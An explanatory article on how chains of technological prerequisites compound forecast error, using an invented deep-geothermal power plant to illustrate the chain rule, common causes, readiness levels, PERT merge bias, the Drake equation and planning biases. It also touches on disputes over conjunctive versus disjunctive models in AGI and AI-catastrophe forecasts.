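# Chained technological prerequisites and how they compound forecast error

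## What a chain of technological prerequisites is

A chain of technological prerequisites is a set of technologies or other conditions that must all be in place before an outcome can happen by a stated route. Forecasts of new drugs, space missions, power sources and advanced AI often depend on such chains. The forecaster has to judge several uncertain developments and how they affect each other.

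Suppose a company promises to open, by the end of 2045, a power plant that runs on heat from rock fifteen kilometers underground. Suppose too that five of the technologies it needs do not yet exist:

- a drill that can get through fifteen kilometers of hard rock at a bearable price
- a well lining that stays sealed at 450 °C
- a reservoir, meaning a web of cracks that engineers open in the deep rock so that water can pass through and heat up
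- a filter that takes dissolved minerals out of the hot water before they clog the pipes
- a turbine that can run on that hot, corrosive fluid for years

The plant and its numbers below are invented. Each item on the list is a prerequisite because the plant cannot open by the company's planned route without it. Together the five form a chain. The steps of a chain can run in sequence or side by side, as long as the outcome needs all of them. The company cannot open cracks in the rock until a drill has reached it, but the turbine team can work before the drill team has succeeded.

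### Conjunctive and disjunctive outcomes

An outcome is conjunctive (an AND) if it needs every one of several conditions, and disjunctive (an OR) if any one of them is enough. The company's plant is conjunctive because it needs the drill, the lining and the rest. One of its parts may still be disjunctive. The drill is, for example, if either a tougher mechanical bit or a microwave beam that melts the rock would work.

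Reliability engineers draw the same distinction with gates in a diagram. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains how to use these diagrams to trace an unwanted event back to its causes. The event above an AND-gate happens only if every event below it happens. In one of the handbook's examples, an electrical line loses power only if both fuel cells and the battery fail. Under an OR-gate, one cause is enough. For example, a valve may be shut because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. A third gate covers cases in between, such as a system that fails when any two of its three units fail.

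Engineers can also convert a fault tree into its logical complement, a success tree, which swaps the ANDs and ORs. The company needs all five technologies to succeed, so it fails if any one of them does not arrive. The same situation can therefore be described by a conjunctive outcome ("the plant opens by 2045") or a disjunctive one ("the plant does not open by 2045"). This makes it worth checking whether an author has stated the outcome as a success or a failure before accepting that it is "conjunctive" and hence unlikely.

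### The chain rule

The probability of a conjunctive outcome follows from conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened; in a chain, it is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the derivation starts from the definition: P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). For a third event, one treats "A and B" as a single event and repeats the step:

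P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, also known as the multiplication rule. Each further event adds one more factor, conditional on everything before it.

Let A be a working drill by the end of 2045, B a working lining and C a working reservoir, all by the same date. The first factor is the probability that the drill works by then. The second is the probability that the lining works too, counting only the futures in which the drill works. The third is the probability that the reservoir works, counting only the futures in which both the drill and the lining work.

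The second question is easy to confuse with how promising the lining looks today. The answers can differ because a working drill would be evidence about the lining. It would mean that somebody had learned to make equipment that survives the heat at that depth, and that investors had kept paying. A forecaster who gives the lining a 50% chance today might reasonably give it 80% in that future. The drill's timing could also lower the estimate. If the drill only just met its deadline, in 2044 for example, a year would be left to crack the rock. The NASA manual has a similar case in failure analysis. If a standby unit switches on when the first unit fails, the analyst has to work out the second failure with the standby already in place. With several inputs, NASA adds, the "givens" must include all the preceding events.

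The rule holds whichever event comes first, so a forecaster can choose the order that makes the conditional questions easiest to answer. For the plant, that probably means starting with the drill.

If all five conditional probabilities are 80%, the chain has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so it is unlikely to be completed even though each step is likely. This result holds as long as each 80% figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and the plant needs all five steps.

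### Common causes

An earlier step's success can change the probability of a later step if the two share a common cause, a factor that makes several steps succeed or fail together. A single new alloy might serve the drill, the lining and the turbine. A collapse in the price of electricity might drive away the company's investors and stop all five teams at the same time. Either event would change the odds of the whole chain.

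Nuclear safety analysts use a narrower version of the idea. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts an event as a common cause failure only if two or more components fail or degrade through a single shared cause and "coupling mechanism", close enough together in time to make it uncertain that the system can do its task. Two pumps that break in the same year for unrelated reasons do not qualify. Forecasters need a wider definition that includes shared successes as well as shared failures, but the NRC's test carries over quite well. A forecaster who treats two technologies as related should be able to name the shared cause and explain how it affects both.

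### Whether, when and by which route

The company's promise contains three claims: that a plant of this kind will open, that it will open by the end of 2045, and that it will work by pumping water through cracked rock. Some of these claims could be wrong while others are right. If the plant opens as designed in 2052, the company will have been wrong only about the date. If it opens in 2043 with a different design, the company will have been right about the date but wrong about how the plant would work.

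Multiplying the probabilities that each prerequisite will be met by 2045 combines the first two claims. A forecaster could arrive at 33% while nearly certain that such plants will come eventually, or while strongly suspecting that they never will. People who quote the figure without its deadline tend to treat a forecast about timing as a judgment about feasibility.

The third claim has a different problem. In another possible design, water runs down and back up inside a sealed pipe and picks up heat through the pipe's wall. The water never touches the rock, so this plant needs no cracks in it, and the water carries no minerals, so the plant needs no filter. It does need much more drilling. The drill is therefore necessary for both designs, while the reservoir and the filter are necessary only for the one the company expects to use.

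The reservoir is what philosophers call an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is at least an INUS condition. The reservoir is insufficient because it produces no electricity alone, but it is necessary to the cracked-rock design, which cannot work without it. The complete design would be sufficient to give the company its plant, but it is unnecessary because the sealed pipe would have worked too.

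The 33% is therefore the probability of the cracked-rock route alone. The probability of a deep-heat plant by any route is at least 33%, and higher if the sealed pipe could work where the cracks fail. How much higher depends on which prerequisites the two routes share. Both need the drill, so the sealed pipe doesn't help if the drill is never developed.

Whether a step is necessary also depends on how the outcome is worded. The reservoir is necessary by definition for "a cracked-rock plant by 2045" but optional for "electricity from deep heat". For "cheap clean power for the town", the drill is optional too. One way to test a step is to imagine that the outcome happened without it and try to explain how. If a believable explanation comes easily, the step is necessary only for a particular route, and the probability of the whole outcome should not be multiplied by the step's probability.

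### Roadmaps and readiness levels

Planners who manage chains like this one often start with a technology roadmap. Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describe it as a document that begins with a set of product needs and identifies the critical requirements, the performance targets, and the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting them. They insist on starting from the need, such as a car that uses less fuel, for which lightweight composite materials are one of several possible answers. The alternatives are the "roads", and planners may pick one or, if the uncertainty is high, pursue several at once.

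Technology roadmapping developed in industry in the 1970s, with Motorola as an early adopter, according to IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*. The same page says that a project plan covers what people will do and when, whereas a roadmap gives the reasons why particular investments are necessary and the milestones that a viable product depends on. A well-known case is the American semiconductor industry, whose trade association held a roadmapping workshop in 1992. According to Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, a process of this kind ends with the companies agreeing on shared performance targets, the alternatives for reaching them, and one common path for research.

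Once planners have settled on a path, a forecaster can wrongly assume that every step on the roadmap is necessary. A step may be strictly necessary, or the planners may have chosen it over a workable alternative because of cost. A mistake in a shared plan can also become a common cause of delay for everyone who follows it.

A roadmap sets out what the technologies have to achieve. Engineers commonly use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9, to rate how mature a technology is now. NASA credits the first version, which had seven levels, to Stan Sadin, one of its researchers, who devised it in 1974. The table below condenses the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and applies them to the invented plant's turbine.

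| TRL | What the level means | The turbine at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation of basic principles | Chemists publish a paper on an alloy that resists the hot fluid |
| 2 | Idea for an application | An engineer sketches a turbine blade made of the alloy |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | A sample blade survives a short test in the fluid |
| 4 | Working component in the laboratory | A crude small turbine spins on a bench |
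| 5 | Working component in a relevant environment | A better one runs on a good imitation of well fluid |
| 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype close to the final design runs at full heat and pressure |
| 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | The prototype runs at a real well |
| 8 | Final system, complete and through its tests | The finished turbine passes its trials |
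| 9 | Final system with a record of successful use | The turbine has run in a working plant |

A TRL describes the evidence already in hand and gives no probability or date for future progress. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits US federal programs, states that a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or measure its ability to meet a schedule. A turbine at level 5 might reach level 9 in four years or never advance. The levels are also not evenly spaced, so an average of the five technologies' scores would have no clear meaning.

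The scale still helps show which parts of a plan are at risk. GAO found many programs in which overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology led to higher costs and delays. The guide recommends that a technology reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before a program starts developing a product around it. If a technology falls short, the manager can keep working on it, look for a mature substitute, or ask the user whether the requirements could change. The last two options change the chain itself, so a forecaster who treats the original list as fixed will miss them.

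GAO's guide also describes separate scales for the readiness of connections between parts and of the system as a whole. Five technologies at level 7 have each worked at a real well, but perhaps never at the same one. Getting them to work together is in effect a sixth prerequisite for the company's plant, which the company did not list.

### Why the matter is in dispute for AI

Forecasts about AI raise all of these questions, and people answer them very differently. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided the path to "transformative AGI" into ten steps. They define the term as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The steps include finding the right algorithms, making computation cheap, building capable robots, greatly expanding chip production, and avoiding wars and pandemics that would derail progress. They gave each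 step a conditional probability between 16% and 95%, and the product was 0.4%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give low odds. It says the result would be unfair if it left out parallel paths to the same outcome or used estimates that were not fully conditional, and it says it avoids both errors. It also gives much better odds after 2043, so its low figure is largely a claim about when transformative AGI will arrive.

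Critics of such calculations doubt that all the steps are needed, or that anyone properly conditions each of ten estimates on the earlier steps having happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy* gave this suspected mistake its name. Others start from a different structure, in which any one of several conditions is enough. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, says the claim that AI at the level of human scientists could quickly outperform people has "a disjunctive character", since speed, mathematical ability, or any of several other advantages would suffice.

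Work on AI catastrophe shows the same split. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith, who treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the joint result of six conditions, with Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. The entry describes both views as simplifications, since a real catastrophe might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

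Part of the disagreement is over which outcome to forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it as cheap labor across almost the whole economy, so their chain includes robots and chip factories. An AI could outperform human scientists without meeting that definition, and building it might not require robots or chip factories.

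## How errors combine: steps in sequence, in parallel and as alternatives

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten estimates to get their 0.4%, and any of the ten could be wrong. How much an error changes the result depends on how the estimates combine. The hypothetical power plant is simple enough to show this with exact numbers.

### Multiplying probabilities

Estimating an 80% chance for each of the plant's five prerequisites gave a 33% chance that all five would arrive on time. The combined chance should have been 59% (0.9⁵) if the right figure for each step was 90%, and 17% if it was 70%. Hardly anyone could say whether an untested well lining has a 70% or a 90% chance of arriving on time, yet the plant's chance is 3.5 times as high if every step is at 90% rather than 70%.

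When the probabilities of steps in sequence are multiplied together, a proportional error in one step changes the total by the same proportion. Five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%. Raising one step to 90% multiplies both that step and the total by 1.125, which brings the total to 37%. Raising all five steps to 90% multiplies the total by 1.125 five times, or by about 1.8.

Small proportional errors approximately add when steps are multiplied. If one step is off by a fraction a and another by a fraction b, their product is off by a factor of (1 + a) × (1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and ab is negligible when both errors are small. Suppose each of five steps was given a probability of 80% but should have been given 82%, which is proportionally 2.5% higher. Adding the five errors suggests that the product should be 12.5% higher, and the exact figure is 13.1%.

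The overall probability changes in proportion to each step's probability, so a change of ten percentage points matters far more at an unlikely step. Raising a step from 10% to 20% doubles the overall probability, whereas raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the least likely step.

Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If the correct probabilities were 90% for three of the plant's steps and 70% for the other two, the combined probability would be 36%, close to the original 33%. The large errors come from being too optimistic at every step, or too pessimistic at every step. Drug developers can check for such a bias by comparing their estimates with the records of past trials, but the company has no past plants to compare its estimates with.

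### Durations in sequence

The contrast between scattered errors and a shared lean also appears when a forecaster adds up times. Suppose the company develops five technologies one after another and plans four years for each, or twenty in all. Suppose also that each step's duration has a standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, of one year. In a bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average.

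If x is the error in the first step's duration and y is the error in the second's, the squared error of their total is (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy. When the errors are independent and average zero, the positive and negative values of xy cancel on average, so the average squared error of the total is the sum of the average squared errors of the steps. For five steps, each with a standard deviation of one year, that sum is 5, and the standard deviation of the total is √5, or about 2.2 years. In general, when the steps have independent errors of equal standard deviation, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

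For steps of a given length, the delay from a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each of the five steps takes five years on average instead of the planned four, the program takes 25 years and finishes five years late. Planning in finer detail does not reduce this delay. If the company splits the work into twenty steps of one year, each with the same 25% uncertainty as before, the random part of the total error shrinks to 1.1 years. But if every step still takes 25% longer than planned, the program finishes five years late.

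Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, model this by multiplying each task's independent random duration by one factor that all the tasks in a project share. The factor might represent the organization's skill or the estimator's habits. Relative to the sequence's length, the total uncertainty can't fall below that of the shared factor, whereas without the factor it would become negligible in a long sequence. If the plant's shared factor has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 20%, it contributes four years of uncertainty to a twenty-year program, and the total standard deviation rises from 2.2 years to about 4.6.

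Records of real projects fit the shared factor much better. Trietsch and Baker compared the total of the actual task times in each of nine related projects with the total that independent, unbiased estimates would predict. Eight of the nine would have missed a due date that those estimates gave a 90% chance of meeting, mainly because the estimates were consistently optimistic. In a second family, of five projects, optimism mattered less, but the predicted range was too narrow. Two projects came in below the 1st percentile of the forecast and one above the 99th, which would be very unlikely if the tasks had varied independently. None of the data sets they discuss had a pessimistic bias. The samples are small, but the errors are far too large for bad luck with individual tasks to explain.

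Even random errors cancel only if people pass on the time they save. In the family of nine, no task was recorded as early. Trietsch and Baker call this the Parkinson effect, in which workers who finish early report that they finished on time. If the plant's five teams did the same, and their durations followed a normal distribution, early finishes would no longer offset late ones. Each step would run an average of 0.4 years late, so the program would run two years late even though every original estimate was right on average.

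### Parts that must all be ready

Teams can save time by working in parallel, but the project must then wait for the slowest team. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, illustrates this with dice, using each roll as the duration of a task. One die averages 3.5, so two tasks in sequence take 7 on average. Two tasks in parallel take as long as the higher die, which averages about 4.5. With ten tasks in parallel, at least one die is likely to come up six, and the average duration is 5.8.

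At the plant, the drill, the lining, the filter and the turbine can all be developed at once, while the reservoir has to wait for the drill. Suppose each of the four has even odds of being ready by the start of 2040. If they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, which leaves a chance of about 94% that at least one is late. A manager who asks each team leader for a fair date and hears "2040" four times can easily miss this and conclude that the parts will be ready in 2040.

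How late the last part will be depends on how widely the dates vary. The later of two dates is their midpoint plus half the gap between them. If the dates are independent and normal, with the same average and a standard deviation of s, their midpoint averages out to that same date, so the expected delay is half the average gap. The gap has a standard deviation of s × √2, and the average size of a normal quantity centered on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected delay is therefore half of s × √2 × √(2/π), which is s/√π, or 0.56 × s. With a standard deviation of three years, the later of two parts arrives, on average, 1.7 years after the average date.

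With more parts, the last one has arrived by a given date only if all of them have. If each of n independent parts has a chance F of being ready by that date, the chance that all of them are ready is Fⁿ. Calculating the last part's average arrival date from this requires numerical methods or published tables. The results below assume that each part's arrival date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years.

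| Parts needed | Chance that all are ready by the average date | Average delay of the last part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 25% | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 13% | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 6% | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 3% | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.6 years |

With four parts, the last arrives in early 2043 on average. Each added part lengthens the average delay by less than the one before, but halves the chance of meeting the original date. For even odds that all four are ready, the company needs a date by which each part has an 84% chance of being ready, which is also about three years after 2040. For a 90% chance of having all four, it has to allow almost six years after 2040.

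### Merge bias

Project planners call this delay "merge bias" because it arises where parallel lines of work merge. One of the first large systems for scheduling uncertain work had this bias, and its builders knew about it.

In January 1958 the US Navy began a study of how to track its program to build ballistic missiles for the fleet, which might involve 5,000 separate events. The study produced PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Engineers gave an optimistic (a), a likely (M) and a pessimistic (b) duration for each task, and the planners took (a + 4M + b)/6 as the expected duration. If an engineer at the plant gave two, three and ten years for the lining, the expected duration would be four years. The planners used this formula instead of the likely duration alone because they thought tasks would overrun the likely duration more often than they would beat it.

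The US Navy's planners had allowed for optimism about single tasks. They then laid the tasks out as a network, and where several paths met, they used only the path with the longest expected time. The Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) acknowledged that with this simplification "the estimated expected times of events are too small". It gave the example of two parallel tasks that each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Finishing both takes about twelve and a half months on average, but the Navy's method gives twelve. The planners' "very rough guess" was that the method might be off by a couple of months overall.

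They kept it partly because the correct calculation was too demanding for the medium-speed computers they wanted to use. Paths through a network often share tasks, so their lengths are correlated, and the planners had no convenient formula for the longest of several correlated times. The longest path, or critical path, was also useful to managers because any slip along it delayed the whole program.

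Charles Clark, a member of the PERT team, worked on the missing formula in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (1961). The paper gave formulas and tables for the later of two normally distributed dates, including dates that have different averages or are correlated, and a way to approximate the latest of more than two. Baker and Trietsch (2019) write in *Research Notes for Chapter 16* that the paper should have become a classic but attracted very little attention for a long time.

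Meanwhile, the US Air Force had noticed systematic errors in PERT forecasts and commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) examined the method's assumptions one by one. They found that the shape of the distribution for each task mattered little. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, the serious problem was that PERT gave too early a date unless one path through the network was clearly longer than all the rest. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec found errors in the expected duration of up to 33% in extreme cases and below 5% or 10% in more realistic ones.

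A later example falls between those figures. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, took a 17-day plan, for which PERT gave an expected duration of 21 days, and put three identical copies of it side by side. He then ran a simulation, which repeats the project thousands of times with a random duration for every task. The average was 24 days. Each path had about a 45% chance of finishing by day 21, so the chance that all three would was about 9%.

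The examples differ because merge bias depends on how close the parallel paths are. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (Klingel, 1966) describes a real project in which a manager would have thought his chances very good when they were very poor, and traces such errors to parallel paths with similar averages and large variances. In the plant example, two parts both due in 2040, with a standard deviation of three years, cause an average delay of 1.7 years. If one of them is due in 2034 instead, the average delay after 2040 falls to about two months, because the early part rarely finishes last. When estimating the date, a forecaster can therefore ignore a prerequisite that is far ahead of the others.

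When enough paths merge, though, even small risks on each one can combine into a substantial risk of delay. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended directly on 57 earlier tasks. The program's managers had listed only one risk for a schedule with 3,920 activities remaining, and nobody had run a simulation. If each of the 57 tasks independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them would finish on time would be 56%.

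Simulation accounts for merge bias if the planner's inputs are sound. Baker and Trietsch argue that the focus on merge bias distracted researchers from two other weaknesses of PERT: biased estimates and the assumption that task durations vary independently. In the nine projects above, these weaknesses would have caused missed dates even if all the tasks had run in sequence.

### Alternative routes

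A project that needs any one of several technologies is much more likely to be ready on time than a project that needs all of them. Suppose the company had a third option besides the mechanical bit and the microwave beam, a flame jet that makes the rock flake, and that each of the three drills has a 30% chance of working by the end of 2045. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

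The table of delays applies here in reverse. If three drills each have an average arrival date of 2040 and a standard deviation of three years, the first arrives 2.5 years before 2040 on average. An expert can give fair dates for every method and still mislead people about when the company will have a drill, unless somebody combines the dates.

Errors in the estimates also have less effect. If each drill's probability were 40% instead of 20%, the combined probability would be 78% instead of 49%, or 1.6 times as high. When all the routes are unlikely, the combined probability is close to the sum of their probabilities, so three routes at 1% each give almost 3%.

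Overlooking an alternative route can make the estimated chance of success too low, but never too high. A forecaster who misses the flame jet, for example, gets 51% instead of 66%. Overlooking a prerequisite has the opposite effect. The company's unlisted sixth step, getting the five technologies to work together, would cut the 33% to 26% if it had an 80% chance of its own.

Most real forecasts contain both structures. With a single drilling method at 30% and the other four prerequisites at 80% each, the plant has a 12% chance. If the company backs all three drilling methods and their outcomes are independent, the chance rises to 27%. Adding the two extra methods helps almost as much as making the lining, the reservoir, the filter and the turbine all certain, which would raise the chance with one method to 30%.

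### Common causes

People often estimate how likely each step looks today and multiply the estimates, without conditioning each one on the success of the earlier steps. This is correct only if the steps are independent.

Suppose the price of electricity will either stay high or collapse, with even odds. If it stays high, investors keep paying and each of the five technologies has a 95% chance of succeeding. If it collapses, each has a 45% chance. Overall, each technology has a 70% chance, the average of the two, and multiplying the five 70% chances together gives 17%.

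The correct method is to calculate the probability that the whole chain succeeds in each world, then average the results. In the favorable world, five steps at 95% each have a 77% chance of all succeeding. In the unfavorable world, five steps at 45% each have a 2% chance. The average is 40%, more than twice the naive answer.

The chain rule gives the same 40% if the forecaster conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones. The first technology has a 70% chance. Its success is evidence that the price has stayed high, so the chance of the second rises to 79%. The chance then rises to 86% for the third, 90% for the fourth and 93% for the fifth, by which point four successes have made the favorable world about 95% likely. The forecaster who wrote 70% five times did not update on the earlier successes.

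The effect is the opposite for alternative routes. Suppose each of the three drills has a 55% chance of working in the favorable world and a 5% chance in the unfavorable one, which still averages 30%. At least one drill works in 91% of favorable cases and 14% of unfavorable ones, for an average of 53%, compared with 66% for independent drills. The spare routes help less because they tend to fail in the same circumstances as the first.

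So positive dependence, meaning that the success of one part makes the others more likely to succeed, raises the probability of an AND and lowers the probability of an OR. For two events, this follows from a simple identity:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The formula subtracts P(A and B) because adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the cases where both happen. If P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, anything that raises the chance that both happen lowers the chance that at least one happens by the same amount. If two drills each have an independent 30% chance of working, both work in 9% of cases and at least one works in 51%. In the two-world example, both work in 15% of cases and at least one works in 45%.

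Dependence can also be negative. If the three drilling teams compete for one budget, success for one may mean that the others lose their funding. If no two can succeed, their chances add, and the company has a 90% chance of getting a drill. If all three succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. Similarly, five steps at 70% each can have any joint probability from zero to 70%. The separate probabilities put only loose limits on the combined one, so a forecaster also has to say something about how the parts are related.

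A common cause also shortens the wait for the last of several parallel parts. If the dates of the four parts have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep), the last part arrives 2.2 years after the average date instead of 3.1. The average date may still be wrong for all four.

In the two-world example, the unfavorable world contributes almost nothing to the 40%, so that figure depends mainly on how likely the favorable world is. If electricity prices had a 70% chance of staying high, the plant's chance would be 55%. The forecaster would do better to study electricity prices than to refine the estimate for the filter.

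### Uncertain inputs

A forecaster who writes 80% for a step may think anything from 60% to 100% is reasonable. If that is true of all five steps and the doubts are unrelated, the product still averages 33%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Someone making a single bet on the plant needs only the average, but the spread can completely change the answers to other questions.

The best-known demonstration concerns alien civilizations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of them, given how many stars the galaxy has. People often approach the question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and how long civilizations last. They usually enter a single best guess for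 each factor.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy model to show what multiplying best guesses leaves out. In the model, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the nine best guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that estimate is treated as exact, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and an empty sky seems very hard to explain.

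When they instead drew each factor at random from its range and repeated this many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases. The average number of civilizations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But that average depends heavily on rare draws in which most factors are high, which can produce up to 51,200 civilizations. Half of all draws give fewer than about nine, and many give less than one.

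With ranges meant to reflect current science, Sandberg and colleagues found an average of 27 million civilizations and a median of 0.32. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%, before accounting for the failure to detect anyone else. That figure depends heavily on their uncertainty about the origin of life, as their range for how often life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. As a check, they built forecasts by mixing other researchers' published guesses for each factor, and the chance of being alone was still 30%.

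The main calculation treats the seven factors as independent. But the stars are not independent from the forecaster's point of view, because the same unknown factors apply to all of them. If it is extremely hard for life to begin, it is hard at every star. Any one of 100 billion stars would be enough for the galaxy to have a civilization, so this dependence lowers the probability that at least one does. Using a single best guess for each factor removes the dependence and makes an inhabited galaxy look certain. The same problem can arise in estimates of AI risk that multiply several uncertain premises.

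This matters even with far fewer than 100 billion routes. Suppose twenty companies each try to build a deep-heat plant, each with a 40% chance of success, and all are exposed to the electricity price from the two-world example. Treating the companies as independent would put the chance that all twenty fail at about 1 in 24,000. If they are independent only once the price is settled, the chance is 34%, because a price collapse would probably stop all of them.

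## How people misjudge chains, in both directions

People who judge a chain as a whole tend to overestimate its chance of success, an error psychologists have demonstrated in experiments since the 1970s. If they instead split the chain into steps, put a probability on each and multiply, their estimate can easily be too low. The case for this second error rests largely on one well-known election forecast and the argument that followed it.

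### Betting on compound events

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, described situations in which success depends on a correct choice at each of several more or less independent stages, as when a traveler must pick a means of transport for every leg of a journey. To study how people judge such series, Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had them choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events.

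*Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), describes three bets. In the simple bet, the player wins by drawing a red marble from a bag that is 50% red. In the conjunctive bet, the player must draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. In the disjunctive bet, the player needs at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red.

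The chance of seven reds in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The chance of at least one red from the other bag is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Most players preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one and the simple one to the disjunctive one, choosing the less likely event both times.

The chances differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error better than its size. But most players ranked the chances in the wrong order even though their task was easier than any forecaster's. They knew the exact probability of each of the seven draws, the draws were independent, and they only had to combine the probabilities.

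Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. In one of their demonstrations, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65. With the marbles, people start from the chance of a single draw and don't come down far enough from 90% or go up far enough from 10%.

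In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people working out the first few steps and extrapolating too cautiously from there. The same habit makes estimates too low for whole numbers but too high for probabilities, because every further probability makes the product smaller. A person who multiplies two of the power plant's 80% steps gets 64%, and would still have to adjust down to 33% for the whole chain.

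Tversky and Kahneman expected the bias to matter most in planning and in judging risk. A new product succeeds only if a series of things go right, so its developers will be too optimistic. A nuclear reactor can fail if any one of many essential components fails, so people will think it safer than it is. For a single project these are the same mistake, because overestimating the chance of success means underestimating the chance of failure.

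### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge how long their plans will take. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) cites the Sydney Opera House. In 1957 its planners expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

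Builders of such projects may understate the time and cost on purpose to win political approval, so Buehler and colleagues studied people with less to gain from a false estimate. They asked 37 psychology students, all close to finishing an honors thesis, when they would hand it in. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for a case where everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The averages slightly understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

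A second study, of 104 students, covered everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students had been about 70% to 74% sure of finishing on time, but did so in roughly 40% of cases. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made equally optimistic predictions.

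To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their remarks, past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction.

The students imagined a sequence of steps going well and based their date on it. Nobody gave them a list of steps with a probability for each, so anchoring is not needed to explain these results. Thinking about a plan in detail therefore does not protect against forecast error if it consists of picturing success.

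The bias also depends on who is predicting. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict somebody else's completion time, the observers' estimates were too long. The company's own engineers are therefore the most likely to commit the planning fallacy, while an outside analyst may overestimate how long the work will take. The insiders' dates can still be useful, because the thesis students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew the usual overrun could have adjusted the students' dates and made quite accurate predictions.

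### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy differs from both of these errors, although writers on forecasting often mention them together. A person commits it by rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which cannot be right because A happens every time A and B both happen.

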